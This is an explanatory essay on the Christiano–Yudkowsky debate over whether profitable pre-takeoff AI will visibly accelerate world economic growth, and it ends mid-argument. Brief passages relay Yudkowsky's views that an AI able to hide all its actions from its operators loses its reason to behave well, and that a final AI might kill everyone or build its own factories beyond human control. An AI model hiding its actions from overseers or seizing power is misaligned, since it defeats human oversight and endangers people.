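# The argument that profitable AI must transform the economy before takeoff

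## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Many researchers who worry about artificial intelligence expect it eventually to make the world economy grow many times faster than it ever has, but they disagree about what the years just before that will look like. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that the economy would change first. Before anyone can build an AI able to double the world's output in a year, somebody can build a slightly worse one. It would still be worth a great deal of money, so companies will build it, sell it and put it to work. By the time the most powerful systems arrive, their predecessors should already have pushed growth well above anything on record, and the change will be obvious to anyone who follows economic statistics.

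Critics have challenged each step of the argument. A system that is almost good enough may earn almost nothing, like an aeroplane that can almost fly. Customers and regulators may take years to let AI do work it can already do. A developer might keep its best model for its own use, or the lucrative period before takeoff might last only months, too short to noticeably affect annual economic figures.

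### AGI and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly a person's range of abilities, but people use the term loosely. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between an economist and an AI researcher, Clancy and Besiroglu discussed AI that could do most or all of the tasks people now do, including running companies, designing experiments and directing films. But Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are often forecasting a milder version, which makes the path from AGI to vastly superhuman AI look longer than it otherwise would.

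Defining takeoff-level AI by its economic effect avoids some of this trouble. Here it means AI that could, if deployed, at least double world output within a year. A precursor is a weaker system that exists before takeoff-level AI and shares much of its technology. In these terms, Christiano claims that precursors will transform the economy before takeoff-level AI exists.

Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from having a significant effect on the world to driving growth far faster than any on record. Writers have measured it in incompatible ways. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Cotra says the classic definition is the time from AGI to superintelligence, and calls both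 endpoints slippery.

Christiano's usage differs from all of these because it depends on what happens before the takeoff. In a slow takeoff, precursors have already transformed the economy. In a fast takeoff, they have had little economic effect by comparison. The label misleads people, since a takeoff that is slow in his sense may last only a few years, which would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about the work of the AI forecaster Tom Davidson, reports that Davidson considers "slow" a misnomer. It compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, which would be terrible to ski down even though every point on its face is only a little higher than the point a millimetre away.

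Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI systems improve around the level of AGI) from impact takeoff (how quickly their effects grow). Christiano's argument works only if the two stay fairly close together. Many of his critics could accept that capabilities will improve smoothly and still expect the impact to arrive all at once.

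### Output, growth rates and doubling times

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek described output as the total value of the goods and services that an economy produces. Gross world product (GWP) is the world's output in a year. Economists normally quote its growth in real terms, with inflation removed.

If output grows by a constant fraction *g* each year, its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Conversely, output that doubles every *T* years grows by a fraction 2^(1/*T*) − 1 each year.

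| Years for output to double | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|
| 23 | about 3.1% |
| 8 | about 9.1% |
| 4 | about 18.9% |
| 2 | about 41.4% |
| 1 | 100% |

The top row roughly describes the present. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports the International Monetary Fund's October figures for world growth, which were 3.5% in 2025, with 3.1% expected in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. Besiroglu points to double-digit growth in China, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong at various times, but those economies were catching up with richer ones and could borrow existing technology, which the world as a whole cannot do.

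### The doubling test

Christiano predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also predicted an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Takeoff counts as slow if the four-year doubling comes first, and fast if output jumps to doubling in a year without it. He described the fast case as growth going from 3% a year to 3000% a year "without stopping at 30%/year".

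A four-year doubling of output needs average growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate, but growth need not be that high in every year. Suppose two ordinary years of 3% growth are followed by one year of 30% and one of 50%. Output over the four years rises by a factor of 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.30 × 1.50, or about 2.07. If output then doubles in the following year, this counts as a slow takeoff, even though only two of the years before that doubling were abnormal. Christiano expected a somewhat longer transition. He thought the gap between AI that produces something like 50% growth and AI that produces 100% growth was likely to be years, rather than months or decades.

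Steady technical progress does not guarantee a pass either. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else, and points out that the AI part may add little to the total until just before it far exceeds the rest.

Whether the test gives a slow or a fast takeoff depends heavily on how fast AI grows. Suppose the AI part of the economy starts tiny and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. When the first one-year doubling of total output begins, the AI part is about half the size of everything else, and total output is only about 67% above its level four years earlier. The test therefore gives a fast takeoff, even though AI has grown at a constant rate throughout. If the AI part triples each year instead, total output has risen about 2.2-fold in the four years before that point, and the test gives a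 slow takeoff. The dividing line in this toy economy is a little above threefold growth a year.

The test also depends on how statisticians measure output. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) therefore specifies the figures that statistical agencies produce, under measurement conditions at least as good as those in today's rich economies. Its definition of explosive growth also excludes quick recoveries from disasters, which could double output for reasons unrelated to AI.

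Even good statistical agencies may record only a modest rise in output after a huge advance in some goods, if other goods stay scarce. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100, half of it for software and half for housing. If AI makes the software ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55. If AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs about $50. The second improvement is a thousand times larger than the first, but it lowers the cost of the basket by only about another $5. Agencies do update their baskets, so the official figures would move by more than this if people switched their spending towards software.

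### Value, revenue, profit and output

Much confusion in this debate comes from mixing up four quantities. Value is what a system is worth to the people who use it. Revenue is what they pay for it. Profit is what the AI company keeps after its costs. Measured output is what statisticians record for the economy as a whole.

Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year on two clerks who process its invoices, and an AI service takes over the job for $20,000 a year. The service is worth $100,000 a year to the firm, because that is what the work cost before. The firm is therefore $80,000 better off. The AI company's revenue is $20,000. If it spends $25,000 on computing and staff to provide the service, it loses $5,000.

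World output has not obviously changed, because the firm processes the same invoices and sells the same products. The AI company's fee does not add to GWP either, because GWP counts the value of final goods and excludes what firms buy from one another to produce them. Output rises when the two clerks start producing something else, or when the firm spends its savings on expansion. That may take a month or several years, and output may never rise much if the clerks don't find other work.

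The four quantities can move in opposite directions. If a rival offers the same service for $2,000, the AI industry's revenue from this customer falls by nine tenths while the customer's gain grows. If an AI company spends everything it earns, plus a good deal of borrowed money, on building its next model, it reports a loss even if its customers are very happy with the product. The loss is weak evidence of how useful the product is, and the company's revenue is at best a lower bound on what customers think the product is worth to them.

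Christiano argues that valuable AI will raise world output because expected profit gives developers a reason to build and sell it, and enough of the economy will adopt it to change the total. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so 19% growth adds around $20 trillion in a single year, compared with about $3 trillion at 3% growth. An AI industry could have revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, make its founders very rich, and still fall far short of the doubling test.

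### Where the debate came from

The dispute predates the test. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in a book.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. UberTool sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that such a plan could work, and offered Douglas Engelbart's team as the nearest real case. The team used its own tools to build better ones, and in 1968 it demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.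 It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that these usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools. If he was right, a developer that sells nothing cuts itself off from much of what it needs to improve. Yudkowsky thought human brains were a better precedent for AI than Engelbart's laboratory, because gains feed back far more strongly when a mind improves minds.

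In a February 2018 essay, Christiano took Hanson's side and put the claim in measurable form. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about his later debate with Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky answered the essay in September 2021, section by section in a chat channel, and then argued with Christiano directly. In the transcript, both assume that AI will eventually cause unprecedented growth. Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's sketch of the fast case, writing that he expects no year of 3000% growth. In his main forecast, the economy grows at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone and turns the world to its own purposes. He was willing to count an AI's conversion of the solar system within days as a one-year doubling of output, and on that reading he thought it clear that no four-year doubling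 would come first. His reasons involve thresholds that a nearly finished system does not cross and regulators who would delay useful applications.

Many economists reject the premise these two share. Besiroglu defines explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for a decade or more. Output per person has grown about 2% a year, so explosive growth would be about 20%, close to the pace of Christiano's four-year doubling. Clancy notes that ten years at that rate would bring about ninety years of ordinary progress. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth, once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. Someone with Clancy's doubts can expect AI to be very profitable and very useful without expecting a takeoff.

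### Why the order of events matters

If Christiano is right, governments and firms will get a warning in figures they already collect. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the danger in a slow takeoff becomes obvious before it becomes extreme. That leaves time to test AIs slightly below human level and to win governments' support, though nobody is in control because many companies and states are acting at once. In a fast takeoff, transformative AI may arrive while conventional wisdom still puts it thirty years away. Whatever safety methods exist by then will have to work the first time, and whoever has the first such system will hold most of the power to decide what happens next. People who expect a slow takeoff therefore have reason to work on public policy now, while those who expect a fast one have more reason to finish the technical work early.

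Even if a warning comes, it could leave little time to act. In the example above, where 30% growth precedes 50%, a government that waited for one full year of abnormal figures would have about a year left before output began to double annually. It is also unclear how governments would use that time. Christiano wrote that incredibly powerful AI would appear in a world where "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky thought his own circle would react that way but governments would not. His example was the Covid pandemic, then in its second year. Everyone knew about it, yet American drug regulators still worked slowly, and nobody rushed to build more factories once the rich countries had most of the vaccine they needed.

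## The case that weaker AI would pay first

Christiano expects an economic warning because he expects a weaker but still very useful system to come before each stronger one. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a companion to his 2018 essay, he reduced the case to two claims: that a crude version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a crude AGI would have almost as big an impact as a good one. He thought this reasoning had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

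Getting from there to a doubling of world output takes a few more steps. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, somebody can build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would be almost as useful.
3. Somebody will build it and sell it, because doing so pays.
4. Customers can put it to work soon enough to matter before the better AI arrives.

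If all four hold, world output speeds up before the most powerful AI exists.

Whether a worse system can come first is a technical question that depends on how AI research goes and little on markets. Whether anyone will sell the system, and whether customers will adopt it in time, are economic questions. Knowing exactly what a model can do would not settle whether investors would pay for it or hospitals would use it. The claim about usefulness is partly technical and partly economic, because how many jobs a slightly worse AI can do is a technical question, but the value of its work depends on how badly the economy needs the jobs it cannot do.

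The premises don't specify how long the worse system must exist before the better one. A gap of two hours would satisfy the first premise but do nothing for the economy. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky complained that the essay relied on readers taking "before" to mean five years when it might mean five days. Christiano's argument requires a gap of years, and he needs a separate reason to expect one.

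Christiano answered most objections by pointing to a cruder AI that would come earlier. Some people expect AI to start improving itself suddenly, but he replied that a cruder AI would first improve itself more slowly. Others expect AGI to spread much faster than earlier AI, and he replied that a cruder AGI would take an intermediate time to deploy. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives an example of gradual self-improvement. Early programming assistants such as OpenAI's Codex speed up AI research a little, an AI that helps choose good training settings speeds it up more, and near-human systems do most of the research themselves.

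Yudkowsky thought that this settled nothing, because somebody could write a mirror-image essay that takes fast takeoff as the default and shows that each argument for a slow one is inconclusive. That is a fair complaint about the essay's form, since a default needs its own support. Christiano supports his default partly with the history of technology and partly with an argument about money.

### The investment step

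Because a developer pays for training once and can then run many copies of the model, some people expect a jump when a project spends a huge sum on a single training run. Christiano replied that somebody would have found a smaller run worth paying for earlier. If a project can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months before, it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise $X/2 for one that could "merely radically transform the world" and collect "6 months of absurd profits". He similarly argued that a rival could have spent less earlier, gained a large military advantage, and used it to take the later project's assets.

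Suppose, for illustration, that X is $100 billion, so the weaker system costs $50 billion to train. If investors want a 20% return over their six months, the system has to bring in $60 billion after running costs.

| What happens | Profit needed in each month of sales |
|---|---|
| Sales start at once | $10 billion |
| Customers need three months before they start paying | $20 billion |
| Sales start at once, but half of such projects fail | $20 billion |
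| Customers need three months, and half of such projects fail | $40 billion |

The project may not lose all the training money. If it spent part of the money on chips that are still worth $20 billion when the six months are over, sales have to bring in only $40 billion, or about $7 billion a month in the easiest case.

These sums are enormous for a company, but even $40 billion is only about 0.5% of one month's world output, so a weaker AI could repay its investors well while barely affecting growth. Yudkowsky granted something close to this when he said he could imagine a company making a lot of money by selling a superhuman translator for six months, and pointed out that this would not double world output. Under the investment step, somebody has a reason to build the weaker system. The further claim that this system would transform the economy depends on the premise that it is almost as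 useful as the stronger one.

The step also assumes that half the money buys most of the ability. That is plausible if ability grows steadily with training, but much less plausible if the stronger system gained its ability by improving itself. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about this more than about any financial question. Yudkowsky added that a developer can sell a world-changing AI only if it can control it, and he thought the essay had simply assumed that it could.

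Having several capable developers makes it more likely that one will take the early profit, even if the others prefer to wait. But if three firms each spend $50 billion on nearly identical systems and split $60 billion of profit evenly, each gets $20 billion, and a price war would leave them with less. Investors who expect this may not fund the firms. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Codex, remarking that competing sellers may earn much less than the value they produce.

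Access to capital is harder to take for granted, because investors have to believe in the weaker system before it exists. Yudkowsky thought this was the least realistic part of the argument. As he read it, nobody can spend $1 billion on the key path to AGI before somebody else has spent $100 million on it, so many rich organisations must already know which path is right. He compared this to a world in which companies had built vaccine factories before Covid because somebody had worked out how profitable they would be in a pandemic.

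Yudkowsky pressed the same objection a few days later, in a discussion with Christiano and Cotra. Share prices were then falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer, and he had read about those troubles weeks earlier. He asked why investment in AI should be early and smooth if financial markets, with so many participants, react late. Christiano answered that the market had fallen 1.5% since the previous Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over the two weeks before that. Yudkowsky conceded that a 2% move was close to noise. The example was weak, but his general point still holds, since markets do sometimes miss things.

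Christiano's confidence rested on the amounts of money he expected. In 2021 he put research spending at about $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for hardware. He expected this spending to grow into the trillions before takeoff, largely in the hope of future profit, though he thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too. He roughly estimated total spending on the way to transformative AI, including chip factories and data centres, at $10 trillion. He said a lower total would make a fast takeoff significantly more likely. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if annual research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

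Taken literally, the investment step implies something close to such jumps. If $100 billion is worth spending now, $50 billion was worth spending six months ago, $25 billion a year ago, and about $100 million five years ago. Spending then quadruples every year. In the toy economy described earlier, an AI sector that grew fourfold a year from a tiny base produced a fast takeoff by Christiano's own test. He offered the half and the six months as loose illustrations, and gentler numbers remove the conflict. For example, if the lead is a year instead of six months, spending only doubles annually. But the profit motive alone does not determine how fast spending grows, so it is not enough to establish that output will double in four years before it doubles in one.

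The argument also requires buyers for weaker AI. Christiano thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars of annual revenue just by taking over existing research and development budgets at technology companies. He expected growth beyond that to come from semiconductors, factories, robots, solar panels and the rest of the supply chain for computing. Yudkowsky expected regulators to keep AI out of most of the economy. Only a few companies might be involved. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and Christiano imagined it and its peers reaching 10% to 20%.

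This argument rests on a simpler expectation about research. Christiano said he is surprised when $X of research produces something worth much more than $X, but not when it produces much less, or even ten times as much in a case picked because it worked well. He argued that if a world-ending system could appear from nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear from nowhere too.

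### Why usefulness would improve smoothly

People can buy a slightly worse system only if one exists. Many people who expect a sudden takeoff imagine early AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks over time. In this view, when the handicap disappears, the AI crosses what Christiano called the universality threshold, beyond which it can keep learning by itself and eventually reach any level of ability. If AI is valuable only after it crosses this threshold, its value arrives all at once.

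Christiano thought the picture was wrong because designers choose whichever of many designs is most useful at the time, rather than repairing one fixed design. If generality is very valuable, they will give up speed or pay more to have it early. The first general systems will therefore be slow, expensive or bad in some other way, and will beat the best narrow systems by only a little.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a general AI system can do any office task but costs $800 to do what a person does in an hour. Clerks cost $50 an hour, so almost nobody buys it. If the cost halves every year, then after two years it is $200, and firms that pay lawyers $300 an hour start using it. After five years it is $25, and the clerks' employers switch too. The AI can do every office task from the start, but it becomes useful gradually, and at each switch it is only somewhat cheaper than the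 workers.

In 2018 Christiano believed that researchers could already build a system that would, given enough time, learn its way to arbitrarily high ability, but that they didn't bother because it would be extremely slow. He called this an inside view that he could not defend properly in the essay, and he didn't rest his case on it, but it does explain how he thinks about runaway self-improvement. In the discussion by Christiano and colleagues, he proposed asking how long any given AI system would take to improve itself explosively without human help. He guessed that this time falls by about half each year.

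That guess gave him the separate reason he needed to expect a lead of years. A system that could take off in a day would come after one that could do so in a month. Going from a month to a day takes about five halvings, or about five years, so somebody would have run the slower system long before the faster one existed. Going from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, or about thirteen years. Cotra described the disagreement as being about where the takeoff time starts. A system that can't improve itself at all has an infinite takeoff time. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had a measurement, but Yudkowsky expected the time to drop from infinity to something short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and shrink from there.

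Optimisation smooths progress only where many people are doing it. Christiano said that big jumps happen in fields that attract few people because the results are not yet very important. The hardest case for him was Go. AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and its successors soon became much stronger. Christiano compared these programs with the trend in earlier ones and found roughly sixteen years' worth of progress in about five years. After some corrections he settled on a jump of about ten years, up from his estimate of about five at the start of the conversation. He attributed the jump to how little money anyone had previously spent on computer Go.

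Christiano read the history of aviation similarly. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a sudden success, but other people had to make aeroplanes much better before they mattered economically, and by then aviation was a steadily improving industry. Even the atomic bomb looked less abrupt to him than the jump that Yudkowsky expects from AI. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Christiano estimated that a few more years and a few tens of billions more would have made nuclear weapons a significant but not insane improvement in destruction per dollar.

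Go still shows that a rich company can squeeze a decade of progress into a few years if it enters a neglected field. Christiano's forecast therefore depends on no field near AGI being neglected. Yudkowsky doubted this. He said that companies were spending billions on better software in 2015, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's computers was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. Even if AI as a whole is crowded, the particular line of research that turns out to matter may not be, and nobody can be sure which line that is until afterwards.

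### Humans and chimpanzees

Human evolution is the historical example that worries Christiano most. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, and their ancestors separated only about seven million years ago, yet only humans built nuclear power stations. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this timeline with that of AI research, while acknowledging that the comparison is forced. If the 500 million years since complex animals became common correspond to the decades since AI research began in the 1950s, seven million years corresponds to about one year. An AI at the level of a chimpanzee probably couldn't double world output, so a one-year gap between it and a human-level AI would mean a fast takeoff.

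Christiano called the analogy the best argument against his view but still thought it weak. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Natural selection favors whatever helps an individual reproduce, which for a chimpanzee has little to do with making tools, doing science or passing knowledge on to later generations. It also doesn't favor an ability to do science for benefits that might come many generations later. A few simple changes could therefore have made chimpanzees far better at technology, and human dominance could be almost a side effect of selection for something else.

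Christiano drew from this the general lesson that a process changes smoothly on the measure it is optimising but can change abruptly on others. AI developers will optimise for usefulness, so usefulness should improve smoothly. The blog post illustrates the idea with a company that makes excellent products but has never had a sales department. When it sets one up, sales rise from almost nothing to millions of units, but only because the company had neglected something obvious for years. Firms that want to make money from AI are unlikely to neglect usefulness in this way. If they built a system with the raw ability of a chimpanzee, they would train it for useful work, and Christiano thought the result would be powerful enough to let its owner dominate the world of 2018.

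He also made a statistical point about how much the leap from chimpanzees to humans should change someone's view of AI. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that AI progress is abrupt, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that, before looking at apes, Christiano's story about evolution had a 50% chance of being true. Then a leap like this one was at least 50% likely even if intelligence normally improves smoothly, and at most 100% likely if it improves abruptly. The leap can therefore at most double the odds, to 1 to 2, or a probability of about 33%.

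But if the story had only a 5% chance of being true, by the same reasoning the odds could rise twentyfold, to 5 to 1, or about 83%. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away awkward evidence often do not deserve a high probability to begin with. So how much the chimpanzee example matters depends on how plausible Christiano's account of evolution would have seemed to someone who did not need it to explain the example away. It seems fairly plausible, because chimpanzees clearly were not selected for engineering. But early humans were not selected for it either. As Yudkowsky pointed out, evolution selected human brains for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, and they turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering.

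Christiano also gave a reply that does not depend on what evolution was optimising. He thinks most of the difference between chimpanzee and human brains is size, or changes that usually go along with size. In Christiano and colleagues' discussion, he noted that brains had been growing faster and faster among both primates and birds long before humans appeared. Chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever animals, so whatever made humans unusual had probably been under way for some time. If he is right, an observer who watched brains instead of buildings would have seen the change coming.

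Yudkowsky offered elephants as a counterexample. Their brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, and dinosaurs had bodies large enough to carry big brains without much burden. If brain size were what mattered most, one of them should have become intelligent first. He concluded that humans' ancestors had better brain algorithms, which made larger brains worth having. Cotra and Christiano answered that elephants have fewer connections between brain cells than humans do, and Christiano added that elephants need their big brains mostly to control their large bodies.

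The three did not settle the question, and by the end it was unclear whether they were disagreeing about the right thing. Yudkowsky agreed that most of the improvement since the dinosaurs should already have been present in the last common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans, which allows for a large change during the last seven million years but does not require one. He did say that intelligence would be less frightening to build if human evolution had been mainly a matter of adding more of the same.

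### Years, not decades

Christiano's prediction of 50% growth before 100% growth follows fairly naturally from this argument. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he described AI's usefulness in each field as rising gradually until it matches what people produce. He said one can estimate the time from that point to takeoff by asking how long AI needs to double its impact, which he guessed was about a year and certainly not weeks.

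Suppose people produce 100 units of output a year and AI adds an amount that doubles annually. Simply adding AI's output to people's is a strong assumption, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

| AI output at the start of the year | Total output at the start of the year | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 112.5 | 11% |
| 25 | 125 | 20% |
| 50 | 150 | 33% |
| 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 200 | 300 | 67% |

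If AI output doubles each year and human output stays constant, total growth reaches 50% in the year that begins with AI and people producing equal amounts, then approaches 100% without ever reaching it. Total output can double within a year only once AI output doubles in less than a year. Christiano expected this to happen once AI was doing most of the work of improving AI. He imagined a series of one-year doublings, followed by one that took six months and then one that took three.

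A one-year difference in when AI output speeds up can change whether the takeoff is slow or fast by his test. If the speedup comes after AI output reaches 200, total output has already risen from 112.5 to 300 in four years, so the takeoff is slow. If it comes a year earlier, when AI output equals human output, total output rises from 200 to 500 in the following year. Total output has risen only about 1.9-fold in the four years before that, so the takeoff narrowly counts as fast. The two cases would feel much alike to anyone living through them.

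Christiano's claim is only about the order of events, so it doesn't imply that AI will develop over decades. It could be true of a takeoff that begins next year or in 2060. Hanson did expect something like decades, with AI spreading through the economy as the inventions of the Industrial Revolution had. When Cotra asked how long AI would take to go from subhuman to superhuman, she summed up Christiano's view as a couple of years. He ruled out two hours, while Yudkowsky's answer was closer to "who knows".

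The essay presents slow takeoff as the view on which AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. He said the impact comes sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect it to come later relative to the present. Both claims can be true. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 on either view, the economy changes before then on Christiano's view but not on Yudkowsky's. But if people who expect a slow takeoff also expect superintelligence decades later than Yudkowsky does, the first big changes could come later on their view.

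Christiano thought the world economy would very likely grow 10% in one year before any catastrophe, though this might happen too late to help anyone prepare. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude growth from a pandemic rebound, but he agreed that 10% growth caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's scenario.

In the discussion with Cotra, Christiano also said that before a four-year doubling he did not expect to see a prototype factory that could build another factory in under two years, or an automated researcher that could run machine-learning experiments of the 2020 kind without human input. He also did not expect an AI that could pass a properly run Turing test, in which people try hard to tell it from a human, and yet have little economic value. He allowed that these could appear at the start of the four years, so with world growth at around 3%, any of them would count against him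 today unless growth rose sharply soon afterwards.

He did not expect all automation to raise output much. He expected robots to halve human work in manufacturing with only a very modest effect on GDP, and he expected self-driving cars and lorries to be everywhere.

Christiano also named some signs that would make him think Yudkowsky was right. One was slow growth in the AI industry, which he forecast would become absurdly large quite fast. Another was a sharp break in the relationship between a model's size and its performance. He would also worry if AI was doing much less than it seemed technically able to do, especially if it looked very clever but could do little that was useful until it had the whole picture.

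## The case that precursors may earn little until a threshold

Yudkowsky expected roughly the pattern that Christiano said would change his mind, in which AI looks clever for years but does little of economic importance until it can do nearly everything. He accepted that a slightly worse AI will exist before an extremely powerful one. But he thought almost any invention has an earlier, worse version if one looks hard enough, and that investors could learn nothing from this. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he complained that Christiano's essay kept appealing to the intuition that a precursor with "95% of the technology should at least have 10% of the impact". He could think of many counterexamples but had trouble thinking of a clear case where this was true.

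Yudkowsky's examples in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky include a self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations, which he called economically almost worthless. If nobody knows in advance when the other 1% will come up, every car needs a driver all the time and its owner saves no wages. Once engineers fix the last 1%, the owner saves all the wages. The jump is smaller if the car can signal that it is stuck, because one person in an office can then look after several cars. Christiano thought AI earned little in 2021 mostly because it was still dumb, and much less because it failed to cover every case.

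Yudkowsky argued that small differences in technology can produce large differences in impact. Systems that share components can still differ in ability. AlphaGo, for example, was built mostly from techniques that other researchers already used, but it still broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

The effects of an AI's ability also depend on thresholds in the outside world. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was accurate enough to start replacing other methods. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has good reason to behave well, because they would catch it, but a slightly more capable AI that can hide everything does not have that reason. And if an AI can improve itself, a small gain in ability may lead to many further gains.

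He therefore expected world output to stay on its usual trend until the world ends. He regarded output as one of the smoothest quantities because it adds up so many small things and because most production passes through several stages. If one stage becomes much faster, the others still limit the total. He also expected regulators to keep AI out of much of the economy, and thought laboratory prototypes would be far more advanced than anything on sale. In his account, the final AI avoids these limits by building its own factories outside the existing economy.

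This view allows AI companies to make a lot of money before takeoff. In 2021 Yudkowsky said he could imagine self-driving cars, much better coding assistants and a $100 billion industry of AI companions within ten years, all without AGI. Christiano found this frustrating, because a theory that permits almost anything before takeoff is hard to test.

### Aeroplanes, Bitcoin and Amazon

Some of Yudkowsky's examples support him much better than others. He said that the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, their first powered aeroplane, but that these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower than the Flyer. He is right about flight, since an aeroplane that generates 95% of the lift it needs stays on the ground.

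The economic history supports his view less. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), a study of historical technology trends, found that the airspeed record jumped by more than ten years' progress only once between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary of the study, gives the Flyer's top speed as about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged a few years later. But the Flyer could fly only a few hundred feet, so it was useless for most purposes.

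A real jump came in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster all along, but their speed was irrelevant to an Atlantic traveller until one of them could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. This is the kind of threshold Yudkowsky had in mind. But the aeroplane was a modified bomber, so armies had been paying for its precursors for years before aeroplanes became useful for crossing the Atlantic.

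Bitcoin is a better example of an idea that arrived all at once. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year earlier with all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. But its economic effect was slow. It began in 2009 and took about twelve years to reach a total value of $1 trillion. For most of that time its precursor was Bitcoin a year earlier, which had nearly all of the technology and a good fraction of the value. Christiano thought Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI industry of 2021.

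The same problem is worse in the Amazon example. Yudkowsky asked for an older firm that shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth a tenth as much as Amazon today. Such a firm may not exist, but market value depends on which firm wins the customers. A rival with a slightly worse website can go bankrupt while online shopping overall grows steadily. Amazon's success is therefore weak evidence about whether total output can jump. It weakens the investment step in Christiano's argument, though, because an investor who spends half as much on a slightly worse product may earn much less than half the profit.

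### Humans and chimpanzees again

Yudkowsky put most weight on human evolution. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but have not travelled 10% of the way to the Moon. No other primate can drive a car even at ten times a person's accident rate, although driving is mostly seeing and steering. Christiano answered that evolution did not select for usefulness. That explains why chimpanzees are not engineers, but not why a modest change to a brain made engineering possible. Yudkowsky took the effect of that change as evidence that some designs open up many fields at once.

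He also asked what a believer in smooth progress would have said at various times in the past. Twenty thousand years ago, such an observer could have pointed out that humans ate only as much food as their surroundings offered, and that their stone axes were not very impressive beside a wasp's sting. Christiano thought the observer would also have noticed that brains had been growing unusually fast for millions of years and that culture had been developing quickly for hundreds of thousands. He thought it was basically obvious by then that enormous change was only tens of thousands of years away.

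As Yudkowsky complained, this is easier to say afterwards. Even if Christiano is right, his observer is watching brains and culture, and an observer with only a record of how much food humans gathered might have seen nothing strange until farming began. The example is therefore fairly good evidence that ability can increase greatly well before output does. It is weaker evidence about timing, because humans had to invent farming, writing and science, while an AI can learn them from existing books.

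### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's clearest example is the nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor that physicists built by stacking uranium and graphite. The first pile to sustain a chain reaction did so in 1942 at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. Physicists call the average number of neutrons from each split that cause another split *k*.

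A single neutron leads to *k* neutrons in the next generation and *k*² in the one after that. If *k* is below 1, the total over all generations is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. If *k* is above 1, each generation is larger than the last, and the number keeps growing until something stops it.

Yudkowsky used the analogy of a nuclear pile when Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Two piles with *k* of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost identical machines, but the chain reaction dies out in the first and grows in the second. In the analogy, *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI leads to.

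Suppose that engineers raise *k* evenly from 0 to 1 over ten years.

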